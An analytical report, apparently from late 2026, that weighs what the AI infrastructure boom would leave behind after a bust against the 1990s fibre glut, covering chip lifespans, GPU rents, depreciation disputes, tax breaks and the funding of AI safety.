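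The builders expected traffic to grow much faster than it did. In April 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and attributed the estimate to UUNET, a large internet carrier. In *off-topic*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) traced the figure through another company's paper to a UUNET executive. Odlyzko explained that UUNET's managers had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic. By late 2000 the head of Level 3 was citing a similar figure to financial analysts as proof that it would be years before fibre supply could meet demand.

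Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Internet growth* that the claim that traffic was doubling every three months was impossible. The American internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. At that rate, traffic would have grown 17 million-fold by the end of 2000. Each of the world's 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, when most had modems that could receive at most 28,000. Traffic had grown that quickly only in 1995 and 1996, and since then it had roughly doubled each year.

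Investors also forgot that internet traffic was a small part of what long-distance networks carried. The table shows how much total demand should have grown in four years, based on estimates by Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman.

| Traffic on US long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 1.6 |
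| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 1.7 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 0.7 |
| Total | 100% | | 4.0 |

Demand grew about fourfold over four years. In the same period, companies increased the total miles of installed fibre about fivefold, and better equipment let each strand carry about 100 times as much, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold. If internet traffic had really doubled every three months, total demand would have grown more than 6,000-fold, and even that capacity would have been too little.

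By 2002 only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use, according to the research firm TeleGeography, and bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. WorldCom, UUNET's owner, filed for what was then the largest corporate bankruptcy, and Global Crossing also failed. Level 3 lost 95% of its share value but survived and bought the assets of several bankrupt rivals (Kshirsagar, *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*). Much of the cable lay unused for over a decade, until streamed video and other new uses absorbed most of the surplus in the early 2010s.

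### How much earlier did cheap bandwidth arrive?

As with the railways, the boom's contribution was only the time it saved. Bandwidth prices fell by 65% a year for two years, to about an eighth of their earlier level. If they had fallen by 50% a year without the glut, they would have reached that level one year later. At 35% a year the delay would have been about three years, and at 20% more than seven.

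The faster rates seem more likely, because most of the growth in capacity came from better equipment rather than extra cable. With 2001 equipment, the fibre already in the ground in 1997 could have carried about 25 times the traffic of 2001. At the growth rates in the table, and assuming that the old fibre was full in 1997, it would have run out of capacity in about 2007. The boom also deserves some credit for the equipment, since investors were investing heavily in the companies that made it. A few routes had no old fibre to upgrade.

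Cheap long-distance bandwidth was also of limited use to households until they had faster connections at home. Extra capacity did not create much traffic by itself, either. SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States at the end of 1998. Odlyzko found that traffic grew faster for a short time, then returned to its usual growth rate of a little under 90% a year.

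The timing of American productivity growth also suggests that the leftover cable was not the main benefit of the 1990s boom. In *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math*, a column that Advisor Perspectives republished, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey notes that productivity grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, roughly double the rate of the previous two decades, and then slowed. The faster growth began while companies were still laying the fibre and faded while much of it was still unused. Businesses were gaining from computers and from the internet they already had.

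Odlyzko writes in a mailing-list message, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, that carriers never used some of the surviving cable because better fibre had come on the market. But they had often buried four conduits and pulled fibre through only one, and some later pushed the new fibre through the empty ones. He adds that he would love to have real data on how often this happened. Where it did, the boom's lasting contribution was the trench, the most expensive part to replace.

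### A data centre, part by part

In a data centre, the building and its power supply are the equivalent of the trench, but they make up a much smaller share of the cost. *What is left if the AI bubble bursts?*, a post by the British innovation foundation Nesta, puts chips at about 60% of the cost. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures imply that the whole server rack accounts for about two thirds.

| Part | Useful life | Second use | Likely owner after a bust |
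|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Five or six years in company accounts, up to nine in practice | Running existing models, weather forecasting, science | Hyperscalers, or lenders where a smaller firm fails |
| Building | About 25 years | Ordinary cloud computing | Hyperscalers and landlords |
| Power connection and plants | 15 to 20 years or more | Factories and homes, if the grid can reach them | Utilities, and some AI companies |
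| Cooling | Probably 15 to 20 years | New chips, after refitting, or heat for nearby homes | Whoever owns the building |
| Trained models | Months at the frontier, but copies never wear out | Anything that does not need the best model | Everyone, if the developer published the model; otherwise the developer or its creditors |
| Know-how | A working lifetime or longer | Other software, robotics, science | Employees, and anyone who reads published research |

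To estimate roughly how much the chips matter, suppose that $65 of every $100 is spent on chips and servers, the other $35 buys things that last 25 years, and everything loses value evenly over its life.

| Value left from $100 of spending | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre lasting 25 years | $80 | $60 |
| Data centre, chips lasting 9 years | $57 | $21 |
| Data centre, chips lasting 6 years | $39 | $21 |
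| Data centre, chips lasting 3 years | $28 | $21 |

Data centres would leave much less per dollar than fibre did, but far more dollars have gone into the AI boom. The United States had about $1,050 billion of AI investment in place at the end of 2026. If 35% of that went on long-lived parts, those parts cost about $370 billion, or 1.2% of GDP. The whole fibre boom cost a similar share of GDP, though total AI investment was almost three times as large.

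Frey thinks that, for now, the gains from AI look smaller than those of the dot-com years and the risks to the economy larger. Data centres also cost much more to keep up than fibre. If servers last six years, replacing the servers included in the $1,050 billion would cost about $114 billion a year, or nearly 0.4% of GDP. Replacing $100 billion of fibre every 25 years would have cost about 0.04% of GDP a year in the late 1990s, not counting the equipment at each end of the cable. Each new generation of chips does more work than the last, so part of the cost of replacing servers buys an improvement. But a country that stopped replacing them would lose most of its computing power within a decade, whereas the fibre survived years of neglect.

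### How long do the chips last?

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, estimates that AI chips have a useful life of one to three years. He expects rapid obsolescence and heavy use to leave them almost worthless after a crash, so nobody could build a new business on them the way internet companies did on cheap fibre. If a bust came in 2027, he writes, a data centre full of two-year-old H100s (Nvidia chips that first shipped in 2022) would have little value.

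Operators' records suggest that GPUs physically last longer than the claimed one to three years. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google Cloud retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and that Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. At one American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced six of more than 1,000 cards, an annual rate of 0.36% for the older A100 chip and 0.82% for the H100. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements in less than five months. The V100 evidence is stronger because a national laboratory ran nearly 28,000 of them hard for over five years and only 0.4% had a serious memory error. Zeoli traces the one-to-three-year claim to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed engineer at Alphabet.

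A chip that still works can be worth very little, so what customers will pay to use it is a better test of its value. The H100 prices below come from different kinds of contract, so they are not fully comparable.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8.00 | Market rent |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Short-term |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Short-term |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
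| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| Mid-September 2026 | $2.75 | Short-term |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed transactions |
| Late November 2026 | $3.11 | Index of rents |

In the same week of October, the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes's *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so gaps of 80 cents between sources mean little. Prices for one-year contracts, which give a consistent comparison, rose by 38% in five months. The November index was up nearly 60% on the year, though still below its level in September 2024. The A100, which dates from 2020, rented for between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour in September 2026, while its power and floor space cost about 40 cents. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from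 2020 can generate profit*.

These rents contradict Kshirsagar's claim about useful lives, but they come from a boom, and his argument is about a bust. The rise may also partly reflect shortages of memory and credit, which don't make old chips more useful. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes it partly to soaring demand for AI coding tools and partly to the cost of memory, which made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed buying them. According to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), the financial site ZeroHedge suggested that lenders were advancing less money against chips, so firms that would have bought them had to rent instead.

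By the end of November there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and in its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had reserved. In *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Parekh (2026) reported that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Yet EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that in the last week of the month, rents rose for the H100 and one of the two main Blackwell models, the B200, but fell for the other, the B300.

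If a bust came, the owner of an H100 would keep it running as long as the rent covered its operating cost of 40 cents an hour. The rent could therefore fall about 85% from its September level before anyone had a reason to switch the chip off. Bandwidth prices fell about as much between 2000 and 2002. Old chips could also stay competitive with new ones for longer than they do in a boom. A new chip's main advantage is that it does more work with the same electricity, which matters most when data centres are short of power, and a bust would relieve that shortage.

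Cheap computing of this kind would last only as long as the chips. A chip installed in 2026 and still running in 2034 would give users about six years of cheap computing after a crash in 2028, whereas fibre took about a decade to attract enough traffic. In *The AI Investment Cycle*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, Goswami (2026) argues that the return on AI spending depends on how fast organisations adopt AI, and notes that American factories took about 30 years to gain measurably from electric motors. If AI adoption were that slow, most of today's chips would be scrapped before it was complete.

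### The dispute over depreciation

Investors also argue about how companies record the cost of these chips. A company that spends $60 billion on servers and spreads the cost evenly over six years reports an expense of $10 billion a year. If it spread the cost over three years, it would report $20 billion a year, and lower profits during those years. Large technology companies assume their servers last five or six years, and Amazon cut its estimate for some of its equipment from six years to five in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy.

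Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, says that the longer write-off periods will understate the companies' costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Mike Intrator, the head of CoreWeave, answers that his customers' contracts last longer than the period over which CoreWeave writes off its chips. Those contracts protect CoreWeave only if the customers can pay, and many of them are AI companies that a bust would also hit.

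Zeoli thinks the companies are about right on how long the chips last but wrong to spread their cost evenly over those years. An H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, would have earned about $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. He expects about $12,000 a year from the fourth year on. Depreciation of $6,667 a year takes 21% of that cash in year one and 56% in year six, so profits look best while the chips are new. In his model, depreciation takes 31% of the cash from a fleet growing by 50% a year and 40% from one that has stopped growing. Margins would therefore shrink when building slowed, even if no chips failed and no customers left.

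The way companies account for chips can change how many they buy, though not how long the chips are useful to society. If investors are paying for profits that will shrink as soon as growth slows, they are probably funding more data centres than they would if they saw the full cost.

### Power lines and chip factories

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, accepts that spending on chips will leave little behind, but he hopes for lasting benefits from electricity and chip factories. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in late 2025 that the company had been short of space and power for its chips and expected to use its sites for 15 to 20 years. Thompson argues that American power generation had stagnated for two decades and that AI gives companies a reason to build and governments a reason to cut red tape. If speculative owners went bankrupt, their plants could still sell cheap power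 for decades, especially solar and nuclear plants, which cost little to run.

But much of the new electricity will come from gas. S&P Global expects gas to meet about half of the growth in American data centres' electricity demand by 2030, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). Bankruptcy can wipe out the cost of building a gas plant, but whoever buys the plant still has to pay for fuel.

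Utilities also recover their costs differently from fibre companies. They plan to spend about $1.4 trillion on electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030, which they pay for by charging their customers. When Global Crossing failed, its shareholders and lenders took the loss, so the next owner of its cable could sell bandwidth for less. If a data centre closes after a utility has built a line to it, the utility may ask its regulator to let it charge its other customers for the line. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, expects some utilities to do this. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for very large customers, and some of the new arrangements include exit fees for data centres that leave early.

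Peskoe thinks most of the local equipment would probably be unnecessary if many data centres shut down. New power plants could serve other customers if there were enough demand, and long-distance transmission lines would be useful in most scenarios. Goswami, who otherwise expects AI infrastructure to outlast the firms that paid for it, thinks a dedicated power plant is harder to reuse than the data centre beside it, which can take new tenants. If the site closes, a gas plant or reactor built for it is the wrong size and in the wrong place. Such plants take three to ten years to finish, so some might open after a bust.

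The case for chip factories is stronger in one respect, because they have an obvious second use. The memory plants due to open in 2028 could supply phones and cars if data centres stopped buying, which would undo much of the harm from the shortage. Thompson also values the factories that the Taiwanese company TSMC and South Korea's Samsung are building in the United States, because they reduce American dependence on Taiwan. The boom is only partly responsible for these factories, since Congress had already voted to subsidise chip plants in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

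### Who would collect the benefits?

Kshirsagar's other objection would hold even if the chips lasted for decades. Owners of earlier infrastructure could not collect most of the value it created. A railway charged a farmer by weight and distance and took no share of the crop. It could not easily see which farms were thriving, and it lacked the skills and, eventually, the legal right to go into farming. Power companies and fibre carriers faced similar limits, so most of the gains went to their customers even when a few firms came to own the networks.

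He argues that the hyperscalers face none of these limits. No regulator caps what they charge for AI. They can see which of their customers' products are popular, and they sell competing products. When Netflix rented Amazon's servers, it ran its own software on them, whereas a company that builds a product on a rented AI model also rents the product's reasoning. If this lets the hyperscalers earn enough to cover their costs, there may be no bust, but a few firms will keep the gains. In a bust, only those firms will be rich enough to keep buying chips.

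Part of this argument depends on how much competition survives. Charging by the token, a fragment of text, is the same in principle as charging by the kilowatt-hour, and the seller captures a customer's profits only if the price is high. Prices have been falling. Goswami cites a fall from $60 to about 6 cents per million tokens since 2021 for models of similar ability, and consumer surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that users have kept most of the value so far. The alliances that Kshirsagar describes, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, have also loosened. OpenAI has signed large contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has been renting from SpaceX.

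His worry is more convincing for the years after a crash. Fibre became cheap because its owners went bankrupt and the companies that took over had little debt. Most AI servers belong to companies that would probably survive. In 2025 xAI and four neoclouds accounted for only about 9% of the spending by the main builders. Microsoft would not need to sell its spare servers at a tenth of their cost, and with fewer rivals it might not have to cut its prices either. A fire sale would be mostly limited to the neoclouds' chips, which often secure loans and which lenders would want to sell quickly.

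### Models and methods as the lasting asset

Some of what the boom has paid for does not wear out. Thompson's example from the dot-com years is a small piece of software that Microsoft released in 1999 while trying to crush Netscape, a rival web browser. It let a web page fetch new information without reloading, which made it possible to do real work in a browser. He expects AI's equivalent to come from thousands of people working on related problems at once, including developers of new kinds of chip who could hardly have raised money without the boom.

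Nesta lists several things besides hardware that people could reuse after a bust. Engineers would take their skills to other industries. Companies that reorganised their records so that AI could read them would still have better records. The datasets that developers assembled might be worth more than their machines, just as the landing slots of Monarch, a failed British airline, were worth more than its planes. However, some developers gathered their data without permission and may have no right to pass it on.

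Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are probably the most important item on the list. Goswami estimates that they match the abilities of the best closed models within about six months. Ornn, a company that tracks chip rents, found in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs, and that demand for such models helps to keep older chips in use. After a bust, a university or a small company could run a free model on a cheaply rented H100, which is AI's closest equivalent to a start-up buying bandwidth from a bankrupt carrier. Kshirsagar agrees that open-weight models are the main reason to doubt his conclusion, and wants governments to support them with public computing power. Nesta suggests that governments plan in advance how to buy retired AI servers for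 public use.

An open-weight model stops improving when its developer stops paying for training, and it would gradually fall behind on new facts, programming languages and security flaws. Engineers can fix some of these gaps for far less than the original cost. Closed developers also keep many of their methods secret, so these methods would spread only as fast as staff changed jobs.

As with fibre, the value of the models and methods as a legacy depends on how much sooner they arrived because of the boom. Nguyen estimated American consumers' surplus from AI tools at $183 billion a year in July 2026. If the boom brought tools of that quality forward by two years, consumers gained at most about $370 billion, roughly a third of the $1,050 billion invested. Gains to businesses would be additional. If the boom brought the tools forward by closer to six years, consumers' gains alone would cover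 the cost, even if every chip ended up worthless.

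## Is it fair to compare AI spending with vaccines, climate or basic science?

One way to show what AI money could have bought is to divide it by the cost of solving another problem. The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations food aid agency, estimates that ending hunger by 2030 would cost $93 billion a year, according to UN Geneva's *Ending world hunger costs less than 1% of military spending* (2025). The agency was comparing that cost with military budgets, but the same calculation works for AI. The $755 billion that forecasters expected five companies to spend in 2026 would cover the annual cost about eight times.

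In *AI First*, a report for the progressive Climate and Community Institute, Yau, Haugen and colleagues (2026) think the data-centre boom shows how quickly governments and private companies can build together. They want the state to put that effort into clean energy, social housing and public transport instead. Dubach (2026) writes in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* that the big technology companies spend 75 times the federal science budget on AI.

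These ratios need checking before they can be interpreted. Dubach divides $250 billion by $3.3 billion, which covers only the US government's spending on AI research. All federal research and development comes to around $200 billion a year. The WFP's "less than 1%" compares one year of hunger relief with ten years of military budgets. Comparing one year of each gives about 4%.

### Dividing capex by the cost of a life

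GiveWell, an American organisation, looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life at $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 with cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 with mosquito nets. At $4,500 a life, $755 billion would save 168 million people.

Nobody could save that many lives, because malaria kills about 600,000 people a year and roughly five million children under five die each year from all causes. Preventing every malaria death at GiveWell's prices would cost about $3 billion, or a day and a half of the five companies' capital spending, and additional nets would save no one else. At $6 per net, the full $755 billion would buy 15 nets for every person on Earth.

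Charities could not absorb the money either. GiveWell directed about $430 million in the year covered by its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), based on the report's figure of $303 million, or 71% of the total, for programmes other than its top charities. The five companies spend that total in about five hours. A far smaller transfer is easier to defend. Moving a thousandth of the capex would nearly triple the funds GiveWell directs, and even if saving each extra life then cost $45,000, ten times as much as now, the money would save about 17,000 people a year.

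The calculation also assumes that the owners would have given the money away. A rough estimate of their giving starts from the $600 billion that the boom has added to yearly capex. Judging by past payouts, shareholders would have received about 35 cents of each extra dollar. Suppose they had given away 2% of that, and 1% of their gifts had gone to charities as good as GiveWell's. Those charities would have received $42 million and saved about 9,000 lives. The 2% and 1% are guesses, but even if they make the estimate ten times too low, the result is about 90,000 lives, not 168 million.

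Under the accounting from the start of the report, a dollar given to these charities is worth about $22 if saving a life is worth even $100,000. In the invented example where AI came out 12 cents ahead, it would fall behind if slightly more than half a cent of each AI dollar would otherwise have gone to these charities rather than to ordinary consumption. On the estimate above, the real share is about one-eightieth of that. The health comparison therefore matters little in judging whether the boom as a whole was worthwhile, but it matters a great deal for money whose owner might really have spent it on health.

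The Gates Foundation is such an owner. In September 2026 it pledged $1 billion to widen access to AI (AsiaOne, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*, 2026). The foundation is one of the world's largest funders of vaccines, so it really could spend that money on vaccines instead. At $45,000 per life saved, $1 billion would save about 22,000 people. The AI programmes would have to do more good than that to be the better use of the money, and they may well do so, for instance by helping nurses diagnose patients where there are no doctors. The same comparison applies to grants for AI safety.

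### Federal tax breaks

A legislature can also end tax breaks and spend the proceeds on something else. Krugman says that American taxpayers are in effect subsidising the data-centre boom, especially through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025. That law made permanent "bonus depreciation", which lets a company deduct the whole cost of new equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase instead of over several years.

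The totals that critics quote include much more than this. Groz (2026), in *The American Prospect*, reports an estimate from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks, that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan Chase together received $83 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. ITEP's *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) breaks down the savings for a slightly different group. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla saved $51 billion, but only $15.3 billion of it came from writing off equipment quickly. Most of the rest came from tax breaks for research spending, stock options and sales abroad, which the companies would have received even if they had built no data centres. Microsoft, which is not in that group, saved close to $12 billion from fast write-offs.

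Even those sums are mostly postponed tax. A company that buys $100 of servers ordinarily deducts about $20 in the first year and the rest over the next five. With an immediate write-off, it deducts all $100 at once, so at the 21% tax rate it pays $16.80 less in the first year and $16.80 more over the next five. Brosy (2025), in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, calculates that deducting earlier is worth about $10 of deductions per $100 of computers, which saves $2.10 in tax.

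Wamhoff and Gardner accept that in theory the write-off only changes when tax is due, but reply that a company that keeps buying equipment can go on postponing the tax, which amounts to an interest-free loan from the government. That is true, and the $2.10 is roughly the interest the company saves. If 65% of the $581 billion of American AI investment in 2026 went on equipment that qualifies, the write-off was worth about $8 billion to its buyers. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) cites $178 billion for 2026, but that figure covers every industry and is the total of extra deductions, not the tax saved. The tax on those deductions would be about $37 billion, again mostly postponed.

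The write-off is open to every industry, as its defenders say, but it's worth far more for some purchases than for others. The figures below follow from Brosy's estimates.

| Purchase | Extra deductions per $100, in today's money | Tax saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and servers | $10 | $2.10 |
| Equipment that companies normally write off over 15 years | $32 | $6.72 |
| Factory building (temporary rule) | $65 | $13.65 |
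| Homes, offices and data-centre buildings | None | None |

Servers gain less than most other things that qualify, so the law does not favour AI over power companies or factories. It does favour servers over blocks of flats, which matters if the two compete for the same loans. A company also pays payroll tax on a clerk's wages but not on a server that replaces the clerk. According to Thomson Reuters, ITEP's researchers want a different kind of neutrality, with depreciation rules that treat AI and automation about the same as labour.

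Krugman's word "subsidised" fits best when the company borrows. Brosy explains that with an immediate write-off, a company pays no tax on the return from a project that only just breaks even if shareholders fund it. If lenders fund it and the company can deduct all its interest, the effective tax rate is negative, about −3.5% on average across corporate investments. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also finds that the tax system heavily favours debt. The hyperscalers' recent move from cash to bonds has therefore increased the subsidy for their data centres without any further change in the law.

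The other defence is that the break pays for itself through growth. The best test comes from its supporters. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a paper for the pro-business Tax Foundation, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) modelled a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would deny the write-off to most AI data centres. They estimated that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or $18.2 billion after allowing for a slightly smaller economy. Growth therefore recovers about 40% of the break's cost in that decade. The yearly gain from ending the break turns negative from 2034, as companies claim the deductions they had to postpone.

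The $29.9 billion estimate assumes that only half of data centres do enough AI work for the bill to cover them. Lautz and colleagues' estimates range from $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion under other assumptions about that share and about the bill's exemption for energy-efficient buildings. At the central estimate, Congress could move about $3 billion a year, a little under a quarter of the $13 billion the WFP says it needs to help 110 million people in 2026.

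The most likely alternative to the tax break is help for American workers rather than hunger relief. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would end the write-off for new data centres and add a tax on their revenue. Senator Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, wants the money from the new tax to go first to people whom AI harms economically.

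### State tax breaks

The states give up a similar amount, but this gets less attention. Forty states subsidise data centres, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, most often by exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax. At least 14 don't publish the cost. In those that do, the cost has far exceeded forecasts, according to figures from Bloomberg Government for Virginia and Texas, AutoInformed for Georgia, and TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions* (2026) for Ohio.

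| State | Yearly cost | Earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.6 billion | About $100 million |
| Texas | Over $1 billion | $130 million |
| Georgia | $2.5 billion | About $330 million |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion | $136 million |

These exemptions are worth more per server than the federal write-off. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) records a tax benefit of $1.94 billion in the latest year on $33.2 billion of equipment. That is nearly 6% of the price, compared with about 2% for the federal write-off. The operators reported adding 1,610 jobs that year, so Virginia gave up about $1.2 million per job.

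The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, responds that states almost always exempt business equipment, so exempting servers is normal. Economists mostly agree with the principle, because a tax on a machine raises the price of its product, which the state then taxes again. Defenders also argue that the exemptions attract construction. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which evaluates state programmes for the legislature, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the data-centre investment that received the exemption would not have come to the state without it.

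If the 90% figure is right, a state that repealed its exemption alone would recover very little. Virginia would lose nine tenths of the building and collect about $190 million instead of $1.94 billion. But a data centre that moves from Virginia to Ohio is still built in the United States. Each state's exemption can therefore be decisive in attracting a project, while the exemptions of forty states together have little effect on how many get built. States could redirect the money to other uses if they acted together, and in 2026 several acted at about the same time. TechRadar reports that Ohio repealed its exemption in June and that Illinois and Arizona have since paused theirs.

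Brosy's review of the research gives a rough idea of how much building would stop if every tax break ended. Losing the state exemptions could raise equipment costs by 7% or more, TechRadar reports, and losing the federal write-off would add another 2%. Together these would raise the cost of a whole data centre by about 6%. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that investment falls by 0.7% for each 1% rise in its cost, while a study of American tax records by Zwick and Mahon implies 1.5% to 2%. Investment would therefore fall by between 4% and 12%. In the tax records, small firms responded almost twice as strongly as large ones, so the hyperscalers are probably near the low end of that range, although some projects might move abroad. On these figures, the Senate staff are mostly right that the companies would build anyway.

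### The AlphaFold argument

AlphaFold 2, a system built by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It has predicted structures for 200 million proteins, which are free for anyone to use, and Dubach says more than 3 million scientists have used it. Training it took 128 of Google's chips about 11 days, which would cost about $1.1 million at the price Dubach uses. By comparison, OpenAI spent about $6 million a day running its models in 2024. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, told the *Guardian* in 2025 that he would have kept AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold".

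The $1.1 million covers one training run. It excludes years of salaries, failed attempts and the data. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories spent half a century filling, largely with taxpayers' money. Few sciences have a comparable archive, so another million dollars would not usually produce a similar advance.

Proponents of the boom reply that commerce paid for AlphaFold. Google designed the chips for its own products, AlphaFold borrowed ideas from language software, and Alphabet's profits, which Dubach puts at $132 billion, fund DeepMind. The proponents are right that AlphaFold owed something to business, but DeepMind finished AlphaFold 2 before ChatGPT came out in 2022, using money from search advertising rather than from the current boom.

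Dubach makes a similar point about Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, where scientists invented the transistor. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984 and competition arrived, the research staff fell from about 1,300 to 500 by 2002. He concludes that science needs profits protected from competition, and that the chatbot race has ended that protection. This is a fair reading of one laboratory, but it doesn't show that Alphabet would have put the money into more projects like AlphaFold without the race. Alphabet's long record of share buybacks suggests that much of it would have gone to shareholders.

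Dubach is less convincing when he says that chatbots and scientific systems have almost nothing in common except their architecture. Since he wrote that in April 2026, general-purpose language models have solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, so at least one science now gets results from the same systems that people use as chatbots. Biology may be different, because a model can check a proof on a computer but can't test a drug that way.

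His best point is an argument against comparing budgets at all. He writes that a lack of money never held scientific AI back, and that what mattered was who worked on what. By his figures, 70% of new AI PhDs took private-sector jobs in 2023, compared with about 20% two decades earlier. A government that wants more AlphaFolds would therefore have to compete for those people and pay for the slow laboratory work that produces training data. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in science, received $320 million in its first round, less than Meta's current daily capital expenditure.

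## How much does an extra dollar for AI safety add?

AI safety is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Many of its supporters argue that an extra dollar for safety must do a great deal of good, because the world invests about a trillion dollars a year in AI and spends only a tiny fraction of that on safety. But the value of that dollar also depends on whether good researchers and projects need the money, and whether someone else would have funded them anyway.

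### How much goes to safety now

Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, tracks philanthropic money. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives figures for 13 funders as of November.

| Funder, $ million | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
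| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provides over half of the 2026 total, mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 includes a second Coefficient fund that also covers other catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and the foundation's programme also covers biological threats, computer security and AI's effects on young people. Some dollars appear twice because funders give to one another.

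Government spending is harder to add up. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that it overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere began paying for research, but philanthropy has grown several-fold since. Some programmes also combine public and private money, such as the British government's Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that includes money from foundations and from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The *Genealogy* counts another $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, whose investors expect a profit.

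AI companies may outspend everyone else on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company cautioned that this share does not measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model. Even 1% of the maximum reported in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) would be three times what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

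The funders' $1.85 billion is about $1 in every $540 of Goldman's $1 trillion figure for worldwide AI investment. This understates safety's share because it leaves out safety spending by governments and companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also points out that most AI investment pays for computers that leading developers do not use. Spending on developing new models would be a fairer comparison, but few companies publish it.

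### What would the right amount be?

A small share is too small only if the right share is larger. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tried to calculate it. In his model, people give up some income for a period of years to reduce a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. They should spend a share s of their income such that

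s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times average annual consumption. If the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

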